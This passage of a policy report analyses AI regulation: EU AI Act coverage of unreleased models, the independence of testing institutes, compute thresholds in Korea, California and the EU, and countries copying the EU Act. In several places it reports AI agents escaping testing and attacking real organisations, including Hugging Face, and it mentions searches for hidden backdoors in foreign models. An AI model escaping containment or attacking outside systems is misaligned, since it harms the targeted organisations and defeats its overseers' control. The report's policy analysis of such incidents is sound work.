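The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to these incidents, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the Act excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, calls the Act "product legislation" and says there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before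 release.

In reply, the Commission told Soares that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That position is easier to defend for a model the company later sells than for one it never releases. The Commission also told MLex that using a model inside the company might count as placing it on the market.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, explains how the second reply could work. If a developer builds a model into a system, such as a coding assistant, and its own staff start using it, the developer has arguably put the system into service. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market, so the duties apply to the model too. Pistillo concludes that the exclusion for testing covers only the period before any deployment, inside or outside the company, but concedes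 that the question is open.

On this reading, the outcome depends on what else the company was doing with the model. If the model escaped on its first night of testing, before anyone had used it for work, the company would have a good defence. If engineers in a Paris office had been writing code with it for a month, the defence would be much weaker. The EU would find it harder to apply its rules if the model had been used only in California, because the relevant rules concern systems or outputs used in the Union.

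A separate exemption covers models built and used only for scientific research, but Pistillo argues that it is narrow. It might protect a small model trained to study deception. A company testing its next commercial product probably could not rely on it.

The exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that attacks a real website is certainly acting in the real world, but the companies can answer that they meant to test it in a closed environment and that its escape was an accident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act shouldn't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an agent escapes. Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the law, said it would need updating if the exclusion turned out to be that broad.

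The Commission might avoid part of this dispute by examining how the companies manage risk across all their models, including those already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. A country writing its own law could avoid the dispute altogether by imposing some duties on anyone who runs a powerful model with access to outside networks, whether or not the model is for sale.

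### Should testers hold powers themselves?

The main argument against giving testers powers is still that companies show more to people who can't punish them. Enforcement could also make testers more cautious. The Commission has to let a developer's outside lawyers and experts examine its evidence before it imposes a fine, and the EU's highest court can cancel the fine afterwards. Testers who expect that scrutiny may report only what they can prove. An adviser without powers can tell a minister that a model probably endangers hospitals and that the ministry should prepare, even if the evidence would not satisfy a judge.

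The argument for legal powers is that persuasion fails when it matters most, because a developer is least willing to cooperate when a finding would cost it a lot of money. Rost rates the accountability of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong in its work on medical devices that use AI. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025. Manufacturers must submit evidence for review before they can sell a device in the United States, so the agency doesn't depend on their goodwill, and it can order a recall later. However, most of these devices do one narrow task, which makes them much easier to assess than a frontier model.

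Enforcement powers can also make testers more independent of companies, since they don't have to worry about losing access after a critical report. But enforcement exposes them to political pressure. The Commission negotiates trade with the American government while it decides whether to fine American companies. Its rules for outside experts address only commercial ties, by requiring it to consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

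A country with a large market should probably keep its testers separate from its enforcers but require the testers to report serious dangers to them. The enforcers can then demand access if a developer refuses to cooperate. For a country with a small market, which a developer can afford to leave, the goodwill of developers and foreign institutes may be more useful than the power to fine.

### Washington and London change course

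The Conservatives founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "safety" to "security" in its name and said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute kept testing frontier models, and its funding later grew.

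The American institute changed more. The Biden administration had founded it, and in June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Wählisch notes that the new mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. In his statement, Lutnick replaced the broad aim of AI safety with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers. It also became responsible for comparing American models with rival countries' models and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign ones.

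Lutnick also told the centre to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. By 2025, therefore, governments that had modelled their institutes on the American one in 2024 had a partner with instructions to oppose some of the rules they might write.

The centre kept testing after its redirection. It examined Fable 5's safeguards before release and gained a promise of earlier access from the June dispute, but its budget had not grown.

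### Is redirection a failure?

Voters are entitled to elect a government with different priorities. Wählisch accepts that decisions about acceptable risks are political, but argues that scientific findings shouldn't depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. A minister who moves ten researchers from studying bias to studying cyberattacks has made a choice that the opposition can criticise at the next election. If the minister makes those researchers soften a finding about a favoured company, voters can't judge that decision because they don't know what the researchers originally found.

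Redirecting an institution can still fail the people its old work was meant to help. Someone who loses a job offer because of biased hiring software is not helped by a better cyber range. Before calling a change of priorities harmless, an evaluator should find out whether another body took over the abandoned work and received funding for it.

An institute best shows its independence by publishing findings its government would rather not see. In September 2025 the American centre reported that models from China's DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance and security. The report may well have been right, but it suited the administration, so it is weak evidence of independence. The British institute's account of how its own test agents attacked real organisations is stronger evidence, because it embarrassed the institute. A harder test would be a public warning about a company the government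 was courting.

### What protects an institute

Neither the British nor the American institute had a law of its own when it was renamed, so each government could make the change by announcement. A bill in Congress would authorise money for the American centre until 2032, but authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still decide the amount each year. The AI Office has a firmer legal basis, because the Commission can't remove the Office's duties from the AI Act without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. But a Commission that lost interest could leave most of the Office's powers unused.

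Pralle and colleagues suggest a limited company (GmbH) for Germany, but this would give the institute less independence than its separate legal form implies. German company law lets the owners of a GmbH instruct its managing directors, and the federal government would be the sole owner. The founders would have to restrict those instructions in the company's articles, or preferably in a statute that the government couldn't amend alone. The statute should fix the institute's purpose and reporting duties but leave the choice of tests to its staff, since a list of tests written into law would soon be out of date.

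Funding should run past the next election. Britain's plan extends to the spring of 2030, and the next general election is due by August 2029. A new government could still rewrite the plan, but it would have to cut the money openly rather than let an annual grant lapse.

An institute's right to publish matters as much as its funding. It could have the right to publish its findings after 60 days without a minister's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. Its agreements with developers would need to grant the same right, or a company could still block a report. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could check that the institute had withheld only dangerous details.

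All these protections could also shelter an institute that does bad work. Thailand's anti-corruption commissioners, for example, used their independence to raise their own pay. An outside review every three years would give parliament better grounds for replacing the institute's leadership than disliking its last report. Neither the minister nor the institute's director would choose the reviewers alone.

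## Borrowing a compute threshold from another country's law

Several laws on frontier AI cover only models whose training passed a compute threshold, so even an independent, well-funded institute can find a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover. South Korea took its threshold from abroad, and when its law came into force in January 2026, the government believed that no model anywhere met the threshold.

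### Estimating training compute

A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. In training it must also work out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more operations. The total is therefore roughly:

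C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations but less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in California and Korea. A model trained on the same text would need about 556 billion parameters to reach 10^26.

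Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model had a trillion parameters but used only 100 billion for each token, an official who put the full trillion into the formula would get 1.8 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above the Korean threshold.

The formula also leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what works. California counts these stages and any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations in its first stage and 4 × 10^25 afterwards therefore exceeds California's threshold. A country that borrowed the number but counted only the first stage would exempt this model.

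### How 10^26 reached Korea

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they secured it and what their safety tests found. No known model had crossed that line, so the order was meant to give officials notice of the next generation of models. The threshold was provisional until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

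The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk, though the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

California returned to the 10^26 threshold in September 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. According to the National Law Review, every developer above that threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model, and those with revenues above $500 million have further duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

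Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, while the Biden order was still in force, and left the threshold to a later decree. The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked the order. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that the draft decree of 8 September proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's governor didn't sign SB 53 until three weeks later.

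In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT cited foreign rules to explain its choice of threshold. Its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions a US standard of 10^26, although the federal standard had ended ten months earlier. A note gives the EU's and California's figures.

An English version of this release also misstates the threshold in one place as 10^26 operations "per second", as does Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The threshold is a total number of operations, however long the training takes. A data centre doing 10^20 operations a second would reach it in under 12 days, but no data centre could do 10^26 in one second. The ministry's attachment gives the figure correctly.

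### What the Korean rule requires

The safety duties in Article 32 of the act apply only to systems that meet three conditions, which Kim Dong-won (2026) lists in ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*: training took at least 10^26 operations, the system uses the most advanced AI technology, and it could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. Kim's article appeared in mid-November 2026, so the rule seems to have gone unchanged for its first ten months.

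A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. The law also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users.

The fines are small. They are capped at 30 million won (about $20,300), and for these safety duties the ministry can impose one only after a company ignores an order to correct a problem, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or fines, though *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, notes an exception for serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Lee argues that the fine is too small to matter to most medium-sized and large companies, and would rather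 phase in and increase penalties than extend the grace period. But the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, according to the law firm Cooley. A developer with many Korean customers would probably take that more seriously than the fine.

Jie reported that in January 2026 the Korean government believed no model, domestic or foreign, met the criteria. The government could not easily have checked this, because developers seldom publish how much compute they use for training.

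### Frontier models below the line

Eleven months later, Anthropic published some of the missing information. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports that the company has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

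So the Korean threshold excludes several frontier models, whatever risks they pose, but it may still cover the most dangerous ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, points out that "most" does not rule out the larger Mythos and Fable models having used more compute, and guesses that they did. If he is right, Korea's rule could cover Mythos 5, which attacked real organisations during the British institute's tests in July.

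A fixed compute threshold covers less over time because developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and estimates that newer methods are about three times as efficient. A developer could then match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, which is the Korean threshold. If efficiency kept tripling every year, matching it a year later would take only about 3.3 × 10^25. At that pace, the computation needed for a given ability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about two years, so copying the EU's threshold instead of California's would have delayed the problem in Korea by only about two years.

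### Which type of failure is it?

Korea's drafters had looked at several foreign rules, and the government knew its own rule covered nothing, so the transfer was not simply uninformed. But the drafters had no results to study, because the federal order had lasted less than 15 months and California's law did not yet apply. They may also have expected models to reach the threshold sooner. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which would have misled anyone who relied on them.

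The transfer to Korea looks incomplete. The EU can cover a dangerous model below its compute threshold by designating it. In Korea, a system must meet the compute threshold and two other conditions to fall under Article 32, so even the most dangerous model is exempt if its training used too little computation. The table applies each rule to five invented general-purpose models.

| Training compute and abilities | EU | California | Korea |
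|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24, can break into hospital networks | Only if the Commission designates it | No | No |
| 1.8 × 10^25, nothing dangerous | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | No | No |
| 8 × 10^25, can break into hospital networks | Yes | No | No |
| 2 × 10^26, nothing dangerous | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Yes | Probably not |
| 2 × 10^26, can break into hospital networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it uses the most advanced technology |

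California's law would also miss the third model, but it provides for a yearly review of the definition. Korea's government can amend its decree at any time, but that helps only if someone decides to check whether the decree needs amending.

One could also call the transfer inappropriate. American companies trained most of the leading models, and the Biden order was meant to give the US government early notice of what they were building. Korea's hospitals and banks mainly face risks from models trained abroad. The threshold doesn't give Korean officials advance notice of those models, and a large American developer won't provide it just to avoid a $20,300 fine. However, changing the threshold is much easier than changing where companies train their models, so treating the transfer as incomplete is more useful to the government.

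### The case for a high, shared number

A developer that sells in several countries saves some work if they all use the same threshold, because it can calculate a model's total compute once and know whether the model is above the threshold in all of them. Korea is a mid-sized market for American developers, and a different threshold there might have given them a reason to delay releases. The ministry has also promised to support the domestic industry, whose models are generally smaller than the American ones. In a December 2025 survey cited by Lee, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply with the act. Most of their worries were about other parts of the act, but a high threshold did exempt them from the frontier duties.

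The government can also start cautiously and tighten later. Deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man told reporters that the act "passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case for SB 53, provided the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

The argument about compliance is sound if the countries also count the same stages of training. The argument for starting cautiously is weaker, because a government tests a law by applying it, and this one gave the ministry no companies to supervise and no risk reports to read. If the grace period ends in January 2027 with no model covered, officials will know little more about supervising frontier developers than they did a year earlier. A reporting duty without fines would have been just as cautious, and officials would have learned from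 it.

A copied threshold also stops matching if the original changes, and California could soon drop the number that Korea's law matches. California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change SB 53's definitions (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The state has other reasons to reconsider the law. SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, the governor announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is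 getting even stronger*).

### What could replace or supplement the number

ITIF wants Korea to drop the compute threshold altogether. It argues that compute measures how much computation went into training rather than what the model does in use, that different kinds of AI need very different amounts, and that a small change after training can greatly increase a model's impact. These objections are largely right, but any replacement has to be workable. California's statute, reproduced by Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, gives useful standards for judging one. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two standards but badly on the third, as the guessing about Claude shows.

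Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger. A law could impose duties on the developer of any model that can break into a realistic copy of a hospital network. But testers can't run the test until the model exists, and they need access to the model and a test that is still hard enough. ITIF proposes that Korea's AI safety institute examine models after deployment. That could reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but it would be too late to warn a hospital before the release.

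OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A model could become much better at hacking during that stage without any change in its pretraining loss.

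**Developer size** is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts. A committee of the California Assembly added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and the final law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Korea already uses size elsewhere in its act, which requires a foreign company without a Korean office to appoint a local representative if it had a trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services or an average of a million daily Korean users. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a new laboratory with rich investors can train a powerful model before it earns anything.

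A size test works better as an addition to a low compute threshold, because it addresses the main complaint about low thresholds. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to the threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. He puts the leading models at about 10^27 and warns that the lower threshold would raise costs for smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figures weaken the claim that 10^25 is far from the frontier, but they don't resolve the concern about costs. A revenue test would exempt most of the companies Sacks has in mind.

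A law can let an authority designate models that warrant regulation but fall below every numerical threshold. The authority needs staff who can recognise these models and enough independence to designate them. Companies also find designation hard to predict, but a country could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its criteria and answering developers' questions before release.

Scheduled review needs less expertise, but someone has to collect the evidence. If developers don't tell the government how much compute they used and how their models performed, the reviewers will have to rely on the same outside estimates that were too high for Claude. Someone also has to change the rule when the evidence calls for it, and California's department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

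Korea could borrow from several of these without starting again. The National Assembly would have to amend the act to remove the compute threshold, as ITIF wants, because Article 32 requires one. But the government sets the number by decree and could lower it to 10^25 or even 10^24. A dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would then come under the rule, while the other two conditions would still exempt an ordinary model from a Korean start-up.

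If the compute threshold were lower, much more would depend on the phrases "most advanced" and "broad and serious", which are vague enough to worry companies. The November draft already lets companies ask the ministry whether their system counts as high-impact AI, meaning a system used in sensitive areas such as healthcare and hiring. The ministry has 30 days to answer and can take 30 more. It could offer frontier developers the same procedure, provided they report their training compute and test results when they apply.

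## Copying a broad AI law without the regulators behind it

Korea borrowed a threshold, but other governments are borrowing the general structure of the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act concerns ordinary uses of AI, such as lending, hiring and medical care. A law that broad takes far more officials to enforce than a rule for a handful of frontier developers.

### What others borrow and what it relies on

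Borrowers usually take three parts of the Act:

- Risk classes. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other systems carry few duties.
- Impact assessments. Before they use a high-risk system, some organisations must work out how it could harm people's rights.
- Separate duties for providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work.

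The same company can have systems in several risk classes. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that a bank's software for judging borrowers may be high-risk, while its fraud detection software isn't automatically high-risk. A company can also become a provider by putting its own name on someone else's system or changing it substantially.

Suppose a clinic buys software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Under the Act, the provider has to document the software, manage its risks and show that it complies. The clinic has to use it properly, assign someone to oversee it and watch for problems.

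This division of labour relies on things outside the text of the law. National authorities have to inspect both parties. Technical standards have to turn a general duty, such as adequate accuracy, into something a company can test. Without them, the clinic and the inspector will disagree about what "adequate" means. Courts have to settle such disagreements. The market also has to be large enough that a foreign provider would rather comply than leave.

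### Colombia's Bill 025

Colombia's Bill 025 of 2026 would require risk and impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and monitoring for systems that could seriously affect people's rights, with sanctions for violations. In *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, Arias Rivera (2026), a Colombian human rights lawyer who supports regulating AI, objects that the bill doesn't reach foreign providers as clearly as the EU law does. Arias Rivera also finds it unclear who would carry out the bill's oversight and with what money.

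If the clinic were in Medellín and the software ran on an American model, the clinic might have to explain a system it couldn't inspect, without access to the training data or the developer's own tests. The developer would have both, but might have no legal obligations in Colombia.

This is partly an incomplete transfer, and the legislature could fix that part by adding a clause covering foreign providers. But a provider with few Colombian customers might ignore the clause or leave the market, so the transfer may also be inappropriate. Arias Rivera recommends matching each company's duties to its control over the technology. The clinic would then be responsible for training its staff, checking the software's advice and reporting mistakes, but not for explaining the model.

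The clinic should keep some duties, because without any it would have no reason to ask questions before buying. The government could give the clinic more bargaining power by requiring public hospitals to refuse software that comes without documentation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI similarly sets testing requirements for suppliers.

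In late August 2026 the bill was before Colombia's House of Representatives, so legislators still had time to change it. But the party behind it had left government a few weeks earlier, and legislators might not take it up at all.

### Promised offices that had not opened

*Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, April 2026) compared four governments' plans with what those governments had built.

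| Country | Plan | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Policy of early 2026 proposing seven regulatory bodies and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems | A planned data authority would probably start with a dozen officials from an existing division, most with no background in machine learning |
| Ghana | Strategy launched in October 2023; cabinet approval in February 2026 | The promised Responsible AI Office did not exist |
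| Rwanda | Policy approved in April 2023, at an estimated cost of $76.5 million over five years | The Responsible AI Office had not opened; the last funding figure, from 2023, was $1.2 million |
| Indonesia | Strategy launched in 2020 | The promised AI Ethics Council did not exist |

Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, give a convincing account of how a new agency gets its staff. Their title is less accurate, since all four governments had adopted policies or strategies, not laws. The EU's Act also can't explain all four cases, because Indonesia published its strategy before the European Commission had proposed the Act, and Rwanda and Ghana published theirs before the EU adopted it. Bangladesh is the best example of a country copying Europe, since its policy came later and resembles the Act more closely.

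The other three show that governments find it easier to announce an office than to pay for one, whichever model they follow. Rwanda's $1.2 million was less than 2% of the planned cost, but the figure dates from the plan's first year and is weak evidence of its funding now. Any of these offices could also have opened since April. The signs would be a director, a line in the national budget and a first decision.

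The companies a government plans to regulate may also help write its policy. Chowdhury and Das report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, which followed a Google report recommending that the country prioritize cloud computing, a service Google sells.

### Heavier adaptation in Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam changed more of what it borrowed. Its law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, has three risk classes, but only systems on a list issued by the prime minister face the strictest duties, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The list, dated 30 June, names 46 systems in transport, education, healthcare, banking, judicial proceedings, and ethnicity and religion (China Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam*). A hospital can therefore check whether its software is on the list instead of paying a lawyer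 to interpret a definition.

Some listed systems need outside certification. For other high-risk systems, providers can assess themselves or hire a registered organisation. The EU also lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, so the difference is smaller than the law firm Baker McKenzie suggests when it describes this as a departure from the EU's approach.

The choice of sectors is a bigger change. The EU's high-risk list covers hiring, which Vietnam's six sectors do not, and it has no separate category for ethnicity and religion. Vietnam adapted the law to its government's priorities, which may differ from protecting the people whom AI systems assess.

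Vietnam also gave existing systems more time: 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, and 12 months elsewhere, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). But a decree with the criteria for the classes took effect only on 1 May (Digital Policy Alert's *Decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence*). The list of systems the law treated most strictly followed two months later, so companies could not consult it for the first four months.

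Brazil has moved more slowly. Its Senate unanimously approved a risk-based bill in December 2024. A year later, the government introduced a separate bill to set up the oversight system, including a new AI council (Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*). Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* explains that the Chamber of Deputies has to combine the two before or during its vote. If the Chamber passed only the Senate bill, Brazil would have the bill's duties without the system meant to oversee them.

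The Chamber had planned to vote on the bill on 27 May 2026. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that on 9 June the Chamber's president said the text was still being drafted and needed an agreement with the Senate. By 21 August there was still no date for the vote, and the October elections made a delay until 2027 likely. Meanwhile, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (TozziniFreire, 2026) reports that the data protection authority and sector regulators had begun to act on AI under their existing powers. If the bill passes, some of the officials who enforce it will already have experience with AI.

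### The original was late too

The EU, with far more money and staff than most countries that copy its AI Act, missed its own deadlines. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. Many did not, and only eight of the 27 had named a single point of contact, according to Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit*. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found that by June 2026, only four of the 21 member states it surveyed had a national AI law in force: Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. The technical standards were also late, and their drafters were aiming for the end of 2026.

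On 7 May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for systems built into products that the EU already regulates will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

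A country that copied the high-risk rules in 2024 or 2025 copied rules that nobody had enforced, so its officials could not have learned from Europe whether the rules reduced harm. Given the delays, a poor country's problems also seem to come partly from the law itself, not only from poverty.

### When the model changes after copying

Vietnam will now apply the rules it copied from Europe before Europe does. An AI system that a Vietnamese hospital or bank was already using in March 2026 must comply by 1 September 2027, three months before Europe's duties for stand-alone systems begin, so Vietnamese inspectors will have few European decisions to learn from.

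A country copying another's AI law first has to notice when that law has changed. Okoro and Radeljić's guide, published in October 2026 for companies in Africa and elsewhere outside the EU, still says that important duties for high-risk systems began in August. A ministry that relied on such guides could keep copying a timetable that the EU had dropped, so it needs at least one official who reads the amendments themselves.

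The ministry should then find out why the original changed. Europe delayed partly because its authorities and standards weren't ready. If the copying country's law refers to the same European standards, the country has to wait for them too or write its own. If it doesn't, and the national bank supervisor is ready, Europe's delay is no reason to leave bank customers unprotected. Lobbying was probably another reason for the delay. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reports that pressure from Washington and from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. A country that isn't under that pressure has no reason to delay its own law because of it.

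Automatically adopting changes to the EU's AI Act makes sense for a country like Norway, which belongs to the EU's single market and is writing the Act into its own law. Elsewhere, it would give control of national law to a parliament that the country's voters can't remove. Other countries would do better to keep the duties in a statute and put the dates and the list of high-risk uses in a decree, which the government would have to review within 90 days of any change to the EU Act.

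Colombia's bill lets the science ministry update the list after public consultation. Arias Rivera worries that this gives the executive too much discretion, since the list determines who has legal duties. Requiring the ministry to publish its reasons and allowing court challenges to each change would reduce that risk while still letting the ministry update the list.

### How far has the Act spread?

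The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Crum distinguishes two forms. In one, other governments use an EU law as a template. In the other, companies apply EU rules everywhere because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product. Both happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which influenced laws in California and Brazil and changed how Apple and Google handle data worldwide.

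The second form works only if companies can neither leave the European market nor treat it separately. Treating it separately may be easier for AI than for data. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but write the full documentation only for European customers. They contrast this with Iradukunda's argument that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets safety measures for the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by country. Both could be right, since Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Hiring software sold in Lagos might then lack the European documentation even though its underlying model had passed European safety tests.

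There is some evidence of the effect on companies, but it is easy to overstate. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had an AI governance framework, 53% of those cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. So about 96 companies based outside the EU cited the Act, or 3% of the sample. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but a company based in Texas does if it sells a covered system in Europe, and many of the American companies in this group probably do.

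Other evidence points the opposite way. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that among AI developers, only the French company Mistral mentioned the EU AI Act in its privacy documents. This is weak evidence, because the Act is not mainly about privacy. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports signs of a revival but notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

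CEPA, a think tank on European policy, argued that the Act had inspired few other governments. It named Peru as the exception and found similar bills only in Canada and Brazil. The article predates Vietnam's law, so its count is out of date, but its doubts about the pending bills remain justified. Brazil's bill has not passed, and according to Schwab and colleagues, a Canadian expert did not expect Canada to adopt a general AI law.

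In the most detailed comparison of legal texts, Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside Korea, drafters had adopted the EU AI Act's high-risk class but not its separate class for general-purpose models. Chile's bill, closely modelled on the Act, has been before its legislature since 2024. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

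The comparison leaves out Vietnam and covers only documents concerned with general-purpose AI, so it would miss an ordinary law on hiring software. Its categories also come partly from the EU Act, which makes the EU look more thorough than it might by another standard. But the comparison fits the other evidence that many countries have borrowed the Act's vocabulary or drafted laws based on it, though few have brought such laws into force. Crum, who declares no outside funding or competing interests, expects governments to keep copying selectively from one another, with the EU as one source among several.

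### The case for borrowing

Trade is the most common argument for copying EU rules, and evidence from data protection partly supports it. When the European Commission decides that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can transfer data there freely. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, cites a study that found digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries that had obtained such a decision. With European support, Kenya adopted a data law modelled on the GDPR, but it still had no such decision when Bhatti wrote.

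Copying the AI Act offers even less, because the Act has no equivalent decision. A Nairobi company that scores borrowers for a German bank may have to comply with the Act whatever Kenyan law requires. A similar Kenyan law would help the company indirectly. Okoro and Radeljić expect European customers to ask suppliers for evidence of testing, data quality and human oversight, and a company that already keeps these records for its own regulator can answer quickly.

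A copied law could also help local buyers bargain with foreign providers. Okoro and Radeljić note that buyers often can't get full documentation because of trade secrets, security concerns or weak contracts. If Colombia required the same file that providers must prepare for the EU, they would lose little by sending a copy. This is a good reason to copy the documentation rules closely, even if the rest of the law needs adapting. But the EU has postponed the documentation duties, so some of the files may not exist until late 2027.

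Supporters also argue that a law can create the capacity it needs. Bhatti writes that Kenya set up its data protection regime in 2019, borrowing heavily from the GDPR. Seven years later, Okoro and Radeljić describe its data protection institutions as active and as a useful foundation for overseeing AI. Kenya's experience suggests that a borrowed law can help build a working regulator, though data protection is a narrower subject than AI in the whole economy.

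Bhatti opposes copying and calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism". The report's publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of ITIF, which wants Korea to drop its compute threshold. Some of the report's evidence is weak. It cites a 9.1% fall in South African output between 2013 and 2018 as a cost of restricting data flows, but the GDPR took effect only in 2018, so the figure can't measure the cost of copying the GDPR. The argument about scarce officials is stronger, and people with quite different politics also make it.

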